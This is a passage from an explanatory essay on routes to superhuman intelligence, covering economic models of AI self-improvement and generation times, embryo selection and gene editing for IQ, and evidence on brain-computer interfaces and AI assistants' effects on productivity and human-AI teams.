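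*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses several ways such estimates could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a subfield, which leaves out work in neighbouring fields that also contributed. Computing power was also growing quickly during the period, and some software improvements are only useful on large computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high computing power but fairly small ones at low computing power. If computing power were held fixed, the true *r* would therefore be lower than the historical one.

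On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise *r*. Most also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress would speed up if AI systems did all the research. Across the three subfields, *λ* averages 1.40 and *β* averages 1.01. With a difference of 0.39, each doubling of software quality makes growth about 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, those 8.5 doublings take about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

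In the toy example with *p* = 1.1, a tenfold speed-up takes 8.2 years. Most of the difference from Chan and colleagues' calculation comes from their higher *p* of 1.39, which would shorten the toy example's time to 2.1 years. The rest comes from their faster start, since doubling every 4.5 months means growing more than sixfold a year instead of threefold.

The average *λ* of 1.40 is strangely high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, whereas most models assume that researchers get in each other's way. The pace depends on *λ* as well as *r*, so a more typical *λ* with the same *r* would delay the acceleration but not prevent it. The tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if *λ* were 1, and about three years if it were 0.6.

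Chan and colleagues also assume that *r* stays constant through all 8.5 doublings, an improvement of about 360-fold, and that computing power, data and hard-to-automate tasks don't hold research back. But the calculation is conservative in that it starts from today's pace, which companies achieve with thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI researchers existed and cost no more to run than current systems, a single leading company could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Switching to full automation could therefore bring a jump in speed before any acceleration began.

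### Whether the loop is strong enough now

In 2026, AI systems do only some of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself. The loop has three links in their account. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and more research effort produces more efficient algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these links, and progress accelerates by itself if that product is above 1.

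Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. In Epoch's data, models trained with ten times as much computing power score about 15 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold increase in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which gives an *r* of 1.

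They conclude from these figures that acceleration requires each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by about 15%. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, models gain about 4.5 points. At roughly 15% per point, that gain doubles research effort, which leads to another doubling of efficiency, and the loop sustains itself. If each point adds only 9%, research effort rises by a little under half, the next round produces a smaller improvement, and the effect dies away.

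Cunningham and colleagues calculate the 9% from recent experience. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. If productivity quadruples over 16 points, each point multiplies it by the sixteenth root of 4, which is 1.09. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

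Several of the inputs to this calculation are weak:

- The fourfold gain is the engineers' own impression, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4% per point.
- The engineers were describing their work with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points run only to Opus 4.8.
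- Engineering is only part of research, which also uses computing power for experiments. A fourfold gain for engineers is therefore less than a fourfold gain in research effort.
- Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Without those figures, the estimate that research effort triples each year is close to a guess.

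The first three suggest that the true figure is below 9%, which would strengthen the conclusion that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself. But a higher *r* could reverse that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been improving tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and 9% is enough. I don't think this evidence justifies confidence in either answer.

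The 9% is also an average over a period when AI systems were becoming much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. They mention OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is compatible with Chan and colleagues' much more dramatic one because the latter describes a laboratory where AI systems do all the research. In the growth equation for such a laboratory, a 1% improvement in efficiency adds 1% to research labour. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the same improvement now adds a little under 0.6% to research effort. Full automation would therefore make the loop almost twice as strong, but progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 1.

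A calculation based on one company may also miss part of the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a different model with a similar threshold, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. It shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold even when each is below it alone. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they get 1.1 units of further improvement from each unit.

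### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone first has to train a new model or build a new chip. Generation time, the length of one round of the loop, determines whether growth can diverge.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on. The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4 years, by which point the computers' speed has doubled infinitely many times.

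Ord shows how much this depends on the rounds becoming endlessly shorter. Suppose no round can take less than three months, about the length of some of today's largest training runs. The first three doublings still take 2 years, 1 year and half a year, but every later one takes three months. After 4 years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. From then on their speed increases 16-fold each year. This growth is extremely rapid but exponential, so the growth rate no longer rises.

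Larger improvements can't make up for a minimum time per round. If *A* starts at 2 and each round squares it, it grows to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, faster than any exponential. But if every round takes at least three months, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each produces a finite result. Ord proves that divergence requires both that the generation times shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum and that the improvements add up without limit. If both conditions hold, the improvements can even become smaller from round to round.

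In Ord's examples, a round of self-improvement could take decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months for better training methods, or seconds for changes to the software around a model. He thinks the loops with very short rounds would soon run out of useful changes, because they leave the model itself untouched. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about shortening the longer rounds, arguing that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI systems could keep speeding them up. That is a good reason to expect rounds much shorter than today's, but it doesn't show that their length could approach zero.

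Burtsev's model gives a similar result. The length of the development cycle limits how fast a laboratory's gains can multiply, however much effort it adds. If each gain leads to 1.5 times as much further gain and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year.

Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the technology approaches some limit. That limit could be physical, or it could be the best that neural networks or the available training data allow.

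Growth can also stall earlier, if AI is good at improving only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". While it lasts, such a spurt could look like the start of an explosion. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before.

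This makes an explosion difficult to recognise in its early stages. Suppose a laboratory saw its systems improve by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. In the standard equation, a rising growth rate always leads to divergence. But Ord points out that this pattern could continue forever without diverging, because a growth rate that rises by a fixed amount each month always stays finite. He concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out divergence, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

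The speed of growth may matter more in practice than whether it ever diverges. If AI systems only made research ten times faster, the growth curve would keep its present shape, with no acceleration after the first jump, but governments and the public would still have to deal with ten years of AI progress every year.

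## Raising human intelligence by biological means

Good and Vinge both considered biology as another route to superhuman intelligence. Biological methods fit the first claim as well as AI does, since people with better brains could look for ways to improve brains further. But the available methods add little, and the ones that might add a lot mostly act on embryos, so the people they produce would need decades to become researchers.

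### Stimulant drugs

Students and shift workers take modafinil, methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamines to stay awake and concentrate. These drugs work within hours, but the benefits are small in healthy, rested people. In a 2023 experiment, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults each of the three drugs and a placebo, in separate sessions. The participants had to work out which set of items was worth the most without exceeding a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent more time and tried more moves, but chose them less well. They didn't find the best set significantly more often.

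Stimulants therefore seem to change how hard people work more than how well they reason. They also don't start a feedback loop, because a researcher who gets more done on modafinil is no better able to invent a stronger drug.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, writes in an *FAQ* that the hard part with such weak methods is finding good reason to believe they raise general intelligence at all. He thinks a method that passes this test could probably be made strong. The evidence on stimulants fits the first point, but the second is less certain, because a drug could have a real but small effect at safe doses and do harm at higher ones.

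### Choosing between embryos

Embryo selection means choosing among embryos without changing their DNA. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory. They can then take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA, and transfer the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence to the womb.

The prediction comes from a polygenic score. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. An embryo's score is the sum of the estimated effects of the variants it carries.

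IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's results spread) of 15 points. Siblings differ less than strangers do, because they inherit their DNA from the same two parents. The genetic variance among them is half that of the population, so their genetic standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2. The expected gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo instead of a random one is:

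gain = *E*(*n*) × *c* × 15/√2

- *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where *n* is the number of embryos. For 10 embryos it is 1.54.
- *c* is the correlation between the score and IQ, which is the square root of the share of variance that the score explains. If the score explains 5%, *c* is 0.224.
- 15/√2 is about 10.6 points.

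With 10 embryos and a predictor that explains 5% of the variance in IQ, the gain is 1.54 × 0.224 × 10.6, or about 3.7 IQ points. The table gives the gain for other cases.

| Embryos | 5% predictor | 20% predictor | 50% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

Quadrupling the variance that a predictor explains doubles the gain from embryo selection, while using ten times as many embryos increases it by only about 60%. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested a similar formula on simulated children with DNA assembled from real people's genomes. With a score that explained 4.3% of the variance, selection gained about 3 IQ points from 10 embryos and 2.5 from five, the typical yield of an IVF cycle.

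Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated a much larger gain in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, about 11.5 points from choosing one embryo in ten. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed that the IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that parents could pick the best embryo. Multiplying 7.5 by 1.54 gives their 11.5 points. In the formula above, this requires a score that explains 50% of the variance in IQ, compared with 5% for the earlier predictor. The two results are therefore consistent, but the larger one assumes a nearly perfect predictor of genetic differences, which doesn't exist. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

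### What companies claim and what others have tested

Several companies already sell predictions of embryos' intelligence. *How to Make Superbabies*, an online essay, puts the gain from Heliospect's service at 3 to 7 IQ points. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight claims 6 to 9 points and accuses another company, Nucleus, of making misleading and unreliable predictions. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) argues that these products have no agreed standard of accuracy and that the companies have little obligation to disclose the studies behind them.

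The formula works only if a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, which it may not. For example, educated parents might pass on certain variants and also fill the house with books. In a score built from unrelated people, the estimated effect of the variants would then include some of the effect of the books. This doesn't harm predictions about strangers, but the part of the score that reflects the books is useless for choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same house.

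Herasight has published what is probably the strongest result between siblings. Its employees, who also own shares in the company, tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score's correlation with results on a 13-question reasoning test was 0.41 among unrelated people (16.4% of the variance) and 0.36 between siblings. Luck affects results on such a short test. After correcting for this and adding a smaller sample of American children, the researchers arrived at a correlation of 0.45, which matches the 20% column in the table. Choosing among five embryos would then give 5.5 points and choosing among ten would give 7.3. Reaching 9 points, the top of the company's range, would take about 20 embryos.

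Outsiders can't check the score because Herasight keeps its method secret. One of the three reviewers urged the journal to reject the study for that reason. The editors published it but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify the accuracy figures.

Independent evidence about published scores is less encouraging. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, studied 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins in Britain. Scores for cognitive and educational traits kept only about half of their predictive power within families, while scores for height kept most of it. Herasight's researchers found a much smaller loss, and they say this was also true of a score they built from public data. The reason for the disagreement isn't clear. The two groups tested people of different ages with different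 tests, and UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than the population. If Herasight's score also kept only half of its predictive power within families, selecting from ten embryos would give a gain of about 4 points instead of 7.

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses a large sibling study to argue that even the best possible score of the present kind would explain only 14% of the variance in IQ within families, enough to gain about 6 points by selecting among 10 embryos. Herasight's 20% is above this limit, but it is corrected for noisy tests and Gusev's limit is not. If the tests behind his limit were as noisy as UK Biobank's, the same correction would raise it to about 23%.

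All these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen modelled two groups of IVF patients, allowing for failed implantation and miscarriage. The expected gain from the best score available in 2016 fell from about 3 points to 0.4 in one group and 0.7 in the other. Better scores would raise these gains but wouldn't give patients more embryos to choose from.

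Parents also can't count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even if doctors could predict the whole genetic contribution to IQ, a child could easily turn out 13 to 19 points above or below the prediction.

### Gene editing and lab-grown eggs

Embryo selection is limited to the combinations of variants in a couple's embryos, but gene editing could in principle add any variant. The best-known tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell's repair machinery changes it there.

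Editing embryos for intelligence is difficult partly because each variant has such a small effect. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits in one embryo, and each edit could also damage DNA elsewhere. Geneticists also mostly don't know which variants to edit. Neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, so a variant with no effect on intelligence can still predict it because it sits near one that has an effect. Such a marker is good enough for choosing an embryo, but editing it would not change intelligence.

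Medicine has got much further with single genes. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing therapy designed for his own rare mutation, but it changed one site in his liver cells, so he can't pass the change on. By the end of that year, at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were working towards editing embryos to prevent disease, which requires far fewer edits than raising intelligence does.

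Lab-grown eggs and sperm would make selection itself more powerful. If scientists could turn skin cells into eggs, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos. They could also repeat the selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with the first description of this idea in its present form, in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom's version has four steps:

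1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which would take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Five rounds would take about two and a half years, compared with more than a century for five human generations. If each round added the 7.3 points in the table, the total would be about 36 points. In practice the gains would shrink, because selection uses up the variation it depends on and each round of mixing separates markers from the variants that affect intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom add that avoiding inbreeding would take many donors or much of the selection effort, so the children would be less closely related to the people who raised them.

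Researchers have bred mice from lab-grown eggs, but doing the same with human cells is proving much harder. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs by placing the nuclei of skin cells in donated eggs. About 9% of them grew into embryos about six days old, the age at which clinics usually transfer them, and all of those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses one donated egg for each egg it makes, so it wouldn't supply hundreds of embryos even if it worked. By the end of 2025, nobody had reported the birth of a child from lab-grown eggs or sperm.

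*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) compares these methods with other ways to produce many people who are very good at solving difficult problems. The others include editing genes in adult brains, transplanting neural tissue, connecting brains to computers and copying brains into software. Benson-Tilsen is most confident in the methods that act through reproduction. He says repeatedly that he made up the numbers in his summary table, so his ranking is one informed person's judgement, but there is a good reason for it. Exceptionally intelligent people already exist, so a reproductive method only has to combine gene variants that people already carry, while neural transplants and computer links would have to raise intelligence in a way that no brain has yet shown to be possible.

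### Objections to selecting for intelligence

A variant that raises intelligence may also affect other traits, and critics worry particularly about autism and anorexia. Herasight's researchers examined 20 psychological traits in nearly 6,000 American children. Those with higher genetic scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and psychosis, and no more signs of autism. This is only moderately reassuring, because the study compared children from different families, and differences in upbringing could explain some of the result. The study also covered only children within the normal range, and nobody knows what would happen to a person who carried far more of these variants than anyone alive.

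Gusev points out that in UK Biobank, variants associated with higher ability in their carriers tended to be associated with lower ability in people whose parents had the variants but didn't pass them on. He doubts that the variants really have opposite effects in the two generations, and takes the pattern as a sign of distortions in the data that geneticists don't yet understand. Comparing siblings avoids much of this distortion, since they have the same parents, but companies still build their scores mainly from unrelated people.

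The scores also work less well for many families. Most of the research has used people of Western European ancestry, as Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out. Herasight reports that its score keeps 66% of its predictive strength in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans, although the second figure comes from only 136 people. A gain of 7.3 points would shrink to 4.8 for African Americans and 4.3 for East Asian Americans. Larger studies of other populations could narrow this gap.

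Selection is safer than editing because it chooses among existing embryos and introduces no new mutations. The ethical objections apply to both. In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that enhancement is easy to justify if choices are judged purely by their consequences. But he argues that the same reasoning gives parents a duty to have the best children they can, which leads back towards the eugenics that defenders of enhancement reject. Defenders reply that parents would choose for themselves, without the state coercion of the old eugenics. Some governments restrict that choice. British clinics may test embryos only for single-gene conditions and chromosome abnormalities, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic scores and PGT-P*.

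### Whether biology can matter before AI does

A child born from an embryo selected today would arrive in 2027 and might start doing research around 2052. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do AI research without people run from the late 2020s to about the middle of the century. Even on the slower forecasts, the first selected children would start doing research at about the same time as AI became able to do it without people. Stronger methods would take longer. If iterated selection became safe in 2036, which would be fast, the first researchers born through it would start work in the early 2060s.

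Few children would also be born through embryo selection at first. Suppose 100,000 children a year, roughly the number of IVF births in the United States, each gained 7.3 points. About 600 of them would have an IQ above 145, compared with about 135 without selection. The country already produces nearly 5,000 such people a year, so the total would rise by about a tenth, which would benefit science but would not be an intelligence explosion. Each round of improvement would also take about 25 years, because people with improved brains would have to grow up before they could improve the method. Iterated selection would speed up the breeding but would not remove this wait. Editing adult brains would remove it, but would require many changes in billions of neurons after the brain has developed.

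If the forecasts are roughly right, the embryo methods are too slow to matter, as some people conclude about biology in general. But Good and Vinge both expected superhuman machines too early, and if AI stalled for several decades, people born through selection could do important work to restart it. Research on lab-grown eggs would also help infertile couples whatever happens in AI.

The opposite conclusion is that AI development should wait until people are more capable. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that amplifying human intelligence would probably reduce the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity, though he invites counterarguments and says he might still decide against pursuing this work. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from developing more powerful AI, and sees more intelligent humans as the best hope of eventually solving the safety problem.

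This argument assumes that cleverer people would use their ability more to make AI safe than to build it sooner. That is plausible if safety is the harder problem, but many of today's most gifted researchers work on making AI more capable. The argument also requires governments to maintain a halt for about 25 years, so that children selected at its start could contribute as adults, and probably for 35 years or more for the children of iterated selection. A five-year pause would give safety researchers more time, but the oldest children selected at its start would be only about four when it ended.

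## Raising human intelligence with computers and AI assistants

Better computers and AI assistants can also make people more capable without changing their brains. They count as intelligence-producing technology because they let people solve problems they could not solve alone. They also avoid the long wait of the embryo methods, since a new program can reach every researcher in a field within weeks, and those researchers are already grown and trained.

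### The early case for amplification

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the figures because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. Once the figures were comparable, he saw what they meant in a few seconds. He admitted that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they would take.

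If a computer had done that 85% instantly, Licklider would have worked nearly seven times as fast. He had studied only himself and feared he might not be typical. Still, his record suggests that the gains would come from having computers do the preparation while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, but hoped for a long interim in which people and computers made the main advances together. He estimated from an Air Force study that this interim might last 15 years, then added that it could be 10 or 500.

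In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a person's tools, language, working methods and training as one system, and argued that native intelligence is rarely its limiting factor. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" works out whether sunlight reflected from a window will dazzle drivers on the road above.

Engelbart wanted to begin with computer programmers. It is easy to tell whether a program works, so researchers could see whether a new tool had helped. The researchers were also programmers. A team of four to six people would build tools for their own programming, use them to build better ones, and so on. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan.

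It is a self-improvement loop like Good's, but with people doing part of the work. Programmers have been running the loop ever since, using each generation of programming tools to write the next, and the result has been steady progress but no explosion. Licklider's record suggests that this is because, once preparation takes almost no time, the pace depends on the 15% the person still does. The loop could speed up further only if the tools began to take over the judgement too.

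Vinge was right that the human brain gives amplification a big head start. In 1993 he thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. But the brain is also the part of the human-computer team that doesn't improve, which he overlooked when he called amplification an easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI. He also assumed that people would have to figure out what human minds are before they could build an AI. The developers of today's language models skipped most of that work by training large networks on human writing.

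### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain and translates them into commands for a machine, or sends signals to the brain. Vinge hoped such links would eventually make people more intelligent, and Elon Musk founded the company Neuralink partly so that humans could keep up with AI. So far, implants have mainly restored abilities that people had lost.

One implant lets a paralysed person write by imagining the movements of a pen, at 90 characters a minute. Another turned attempted speech into text at up to 62 words a minute. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported an implant that got about 97% of words right, from a vocabulary of 125,000, for a man whose motor neurone disease had made his speech almost unintelligible. By early 2026 Neuralink had put its device into about 20 people. The first of them reached 8 bits per second on a test of cursor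 control, against about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.)

These results are remarkable for people who can't speak or move, but a healthy person already talks at about 160 words a minute. The case for giving implants to healthy people depends on the idea that people think much faster than they can speak or type.

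Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human thought is slow. They estimated how much information people use in many activities by counting only the differences that matter to the task. An expert typist produces 2 words a second, of about 5 characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

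People take in information slowly even when they hardly need to move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits per second.

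Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any implant, so he might as well use a telephone. This figure is rough, since the rates in their table run from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski have objected that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries far more information. That exception would be important for controlling a robotic arm, but it matters much less for research, which is mostly deliberate thought.

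A better objection to the prediction is that all these measurements come from people using their ordinary senses and muscles, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that no one has yet measured. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts this but doubts that such a stream would be very fast. An interface with more electrodes records more brain activity, and software can extract more from it, but the person wants to say only some of what it extracts. A word may be active in the brain because the person is reading it, suppressing it or considering it among several others, so the person still has to choose what to say.

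In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues published an experiment on inner speech. Their system could decode some sentences that people only imagined saying, but it also picked up words they had not meant to share. The researchers added a password that users had to think of before the system would start decoding.

Jiang is also sceptical of implants that would write skills into the brain. One pianist's brain activity would not fit another's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so the learner would still have to practise, though perhaps for less time. He leaves open whether an implant could supply facts or abstract ideas, which would be more useful to a scientist, though nobody has come close to doing that.

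Even a perfect output channel would do little for most researchers. Someone who types for one hour of an eight-hour day would get about 14% more done if typing took no time. AI assistants offer more, even without a faster channel, because a twenty-word request can produce a thousand lines of code.

### What AI assistants add

Measuring how much AI assistants help people is difficult because people also change what they do when they use one. They may write longer programs or split one job into several, which makes them look more productive when they are not.

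Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this by fixing the tasks in advance. They work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed. When it was, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

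The tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The setting was hard for the AI systems of early 2025, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers knew them very well. A trial at Google had the opposite result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task and found that AI features reduced their time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly found larger gains for less experienced workers. If that pattern holds, assistants give the least help to the experts who are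 most likely to make the next advance.

METR (2025) was more confident in its finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than in its finding that AI slows them down. The poor estimates are a reason to distrust self-reported gains, including the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported.

METR then repeated the trial with the tools of late 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. But METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the trial missed programmers and tasks for which AI helps most. People who rely on AI don't want to risk having to work without it. This makes such trials harder to run as assistants improve, so METR is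 changing the design.

Other methods give larger numbers but weaker evidence. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked how much more value they created with AI, which can differ a lot from how much time they saved. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but she has not gained a week's worth of value if she would never have spent a week on it. The median gains of 1.4 to 2 times mentioned earlier come from this survey, and according to METR's *Featured Research* there are reasons to doubt their size.

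METR (2026) used records of seven of its technical staff's work in January to estimate that tasks done with the coding assistant Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex project would have taken unassisted. The estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of the contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Both organisations treat these figures as upper bounds, partly because people choose different work when AI makes it easier.

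Speeding up part of the work has a limited effect on the whole, as with the drug that still needs years of trials. If AI makes half of a person's work ten times faster, the person is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. The evidence suggests that by early 2026 assistants were making many programmers somewhat faster, perhaps up to twice as fast in favourable cases, and that the gain was growing. None of these studies measured whether people had better ideas.

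Research outside programming has found that assistants can also make people's judgement worse if they can't tell when to trust them. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly gave some of 758 management consultants access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it worked about 25% faster and did work of about 40% higher quality. On another task, chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it.

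### When a person makes the team worse

A fair test of a human-AI team compares it with whichever member does better alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone did this for 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The teams did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better member alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

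Adding AI tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Teams also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text. Most of the experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so the average may no longer hold. But which of the two is better matters more as AI improves, because it will more often be the AI.

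Later medical trials fit the pattern. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In a 2025 trial that tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care, GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 percentage points, but the doctors with GPT-4 still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

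The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because the researchers wrote the model's instructions carefully and gave it complete cases. Real patients don't come with a written summary. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details and didn't always take up good suggestions.

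Part of the loss therefore comes from poor communication, which better design and training could reduce. The rest comes from people overruling the system when it is right or accepting its answer when it is wrong. They can do better only if they can tell whether the system is right, which becomes harder the more its abilities exceed theirs.

### What happened in chess

Chess has been through all the stages of this process. In 1993 Vinge suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments to find out how much a person could add to a strong program. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, and the next year Kasparov organised a match in which both players could consult a computer. The computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation, and he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier.

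For some years afterwards, people could still help chess programs play better. In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who were also using computers. The amateurs knew which program to trust in which kind of position and which moves to make it examine more deeply. At a freestyle event in 2014, teams of people and programs still won more games than programs playing alone.

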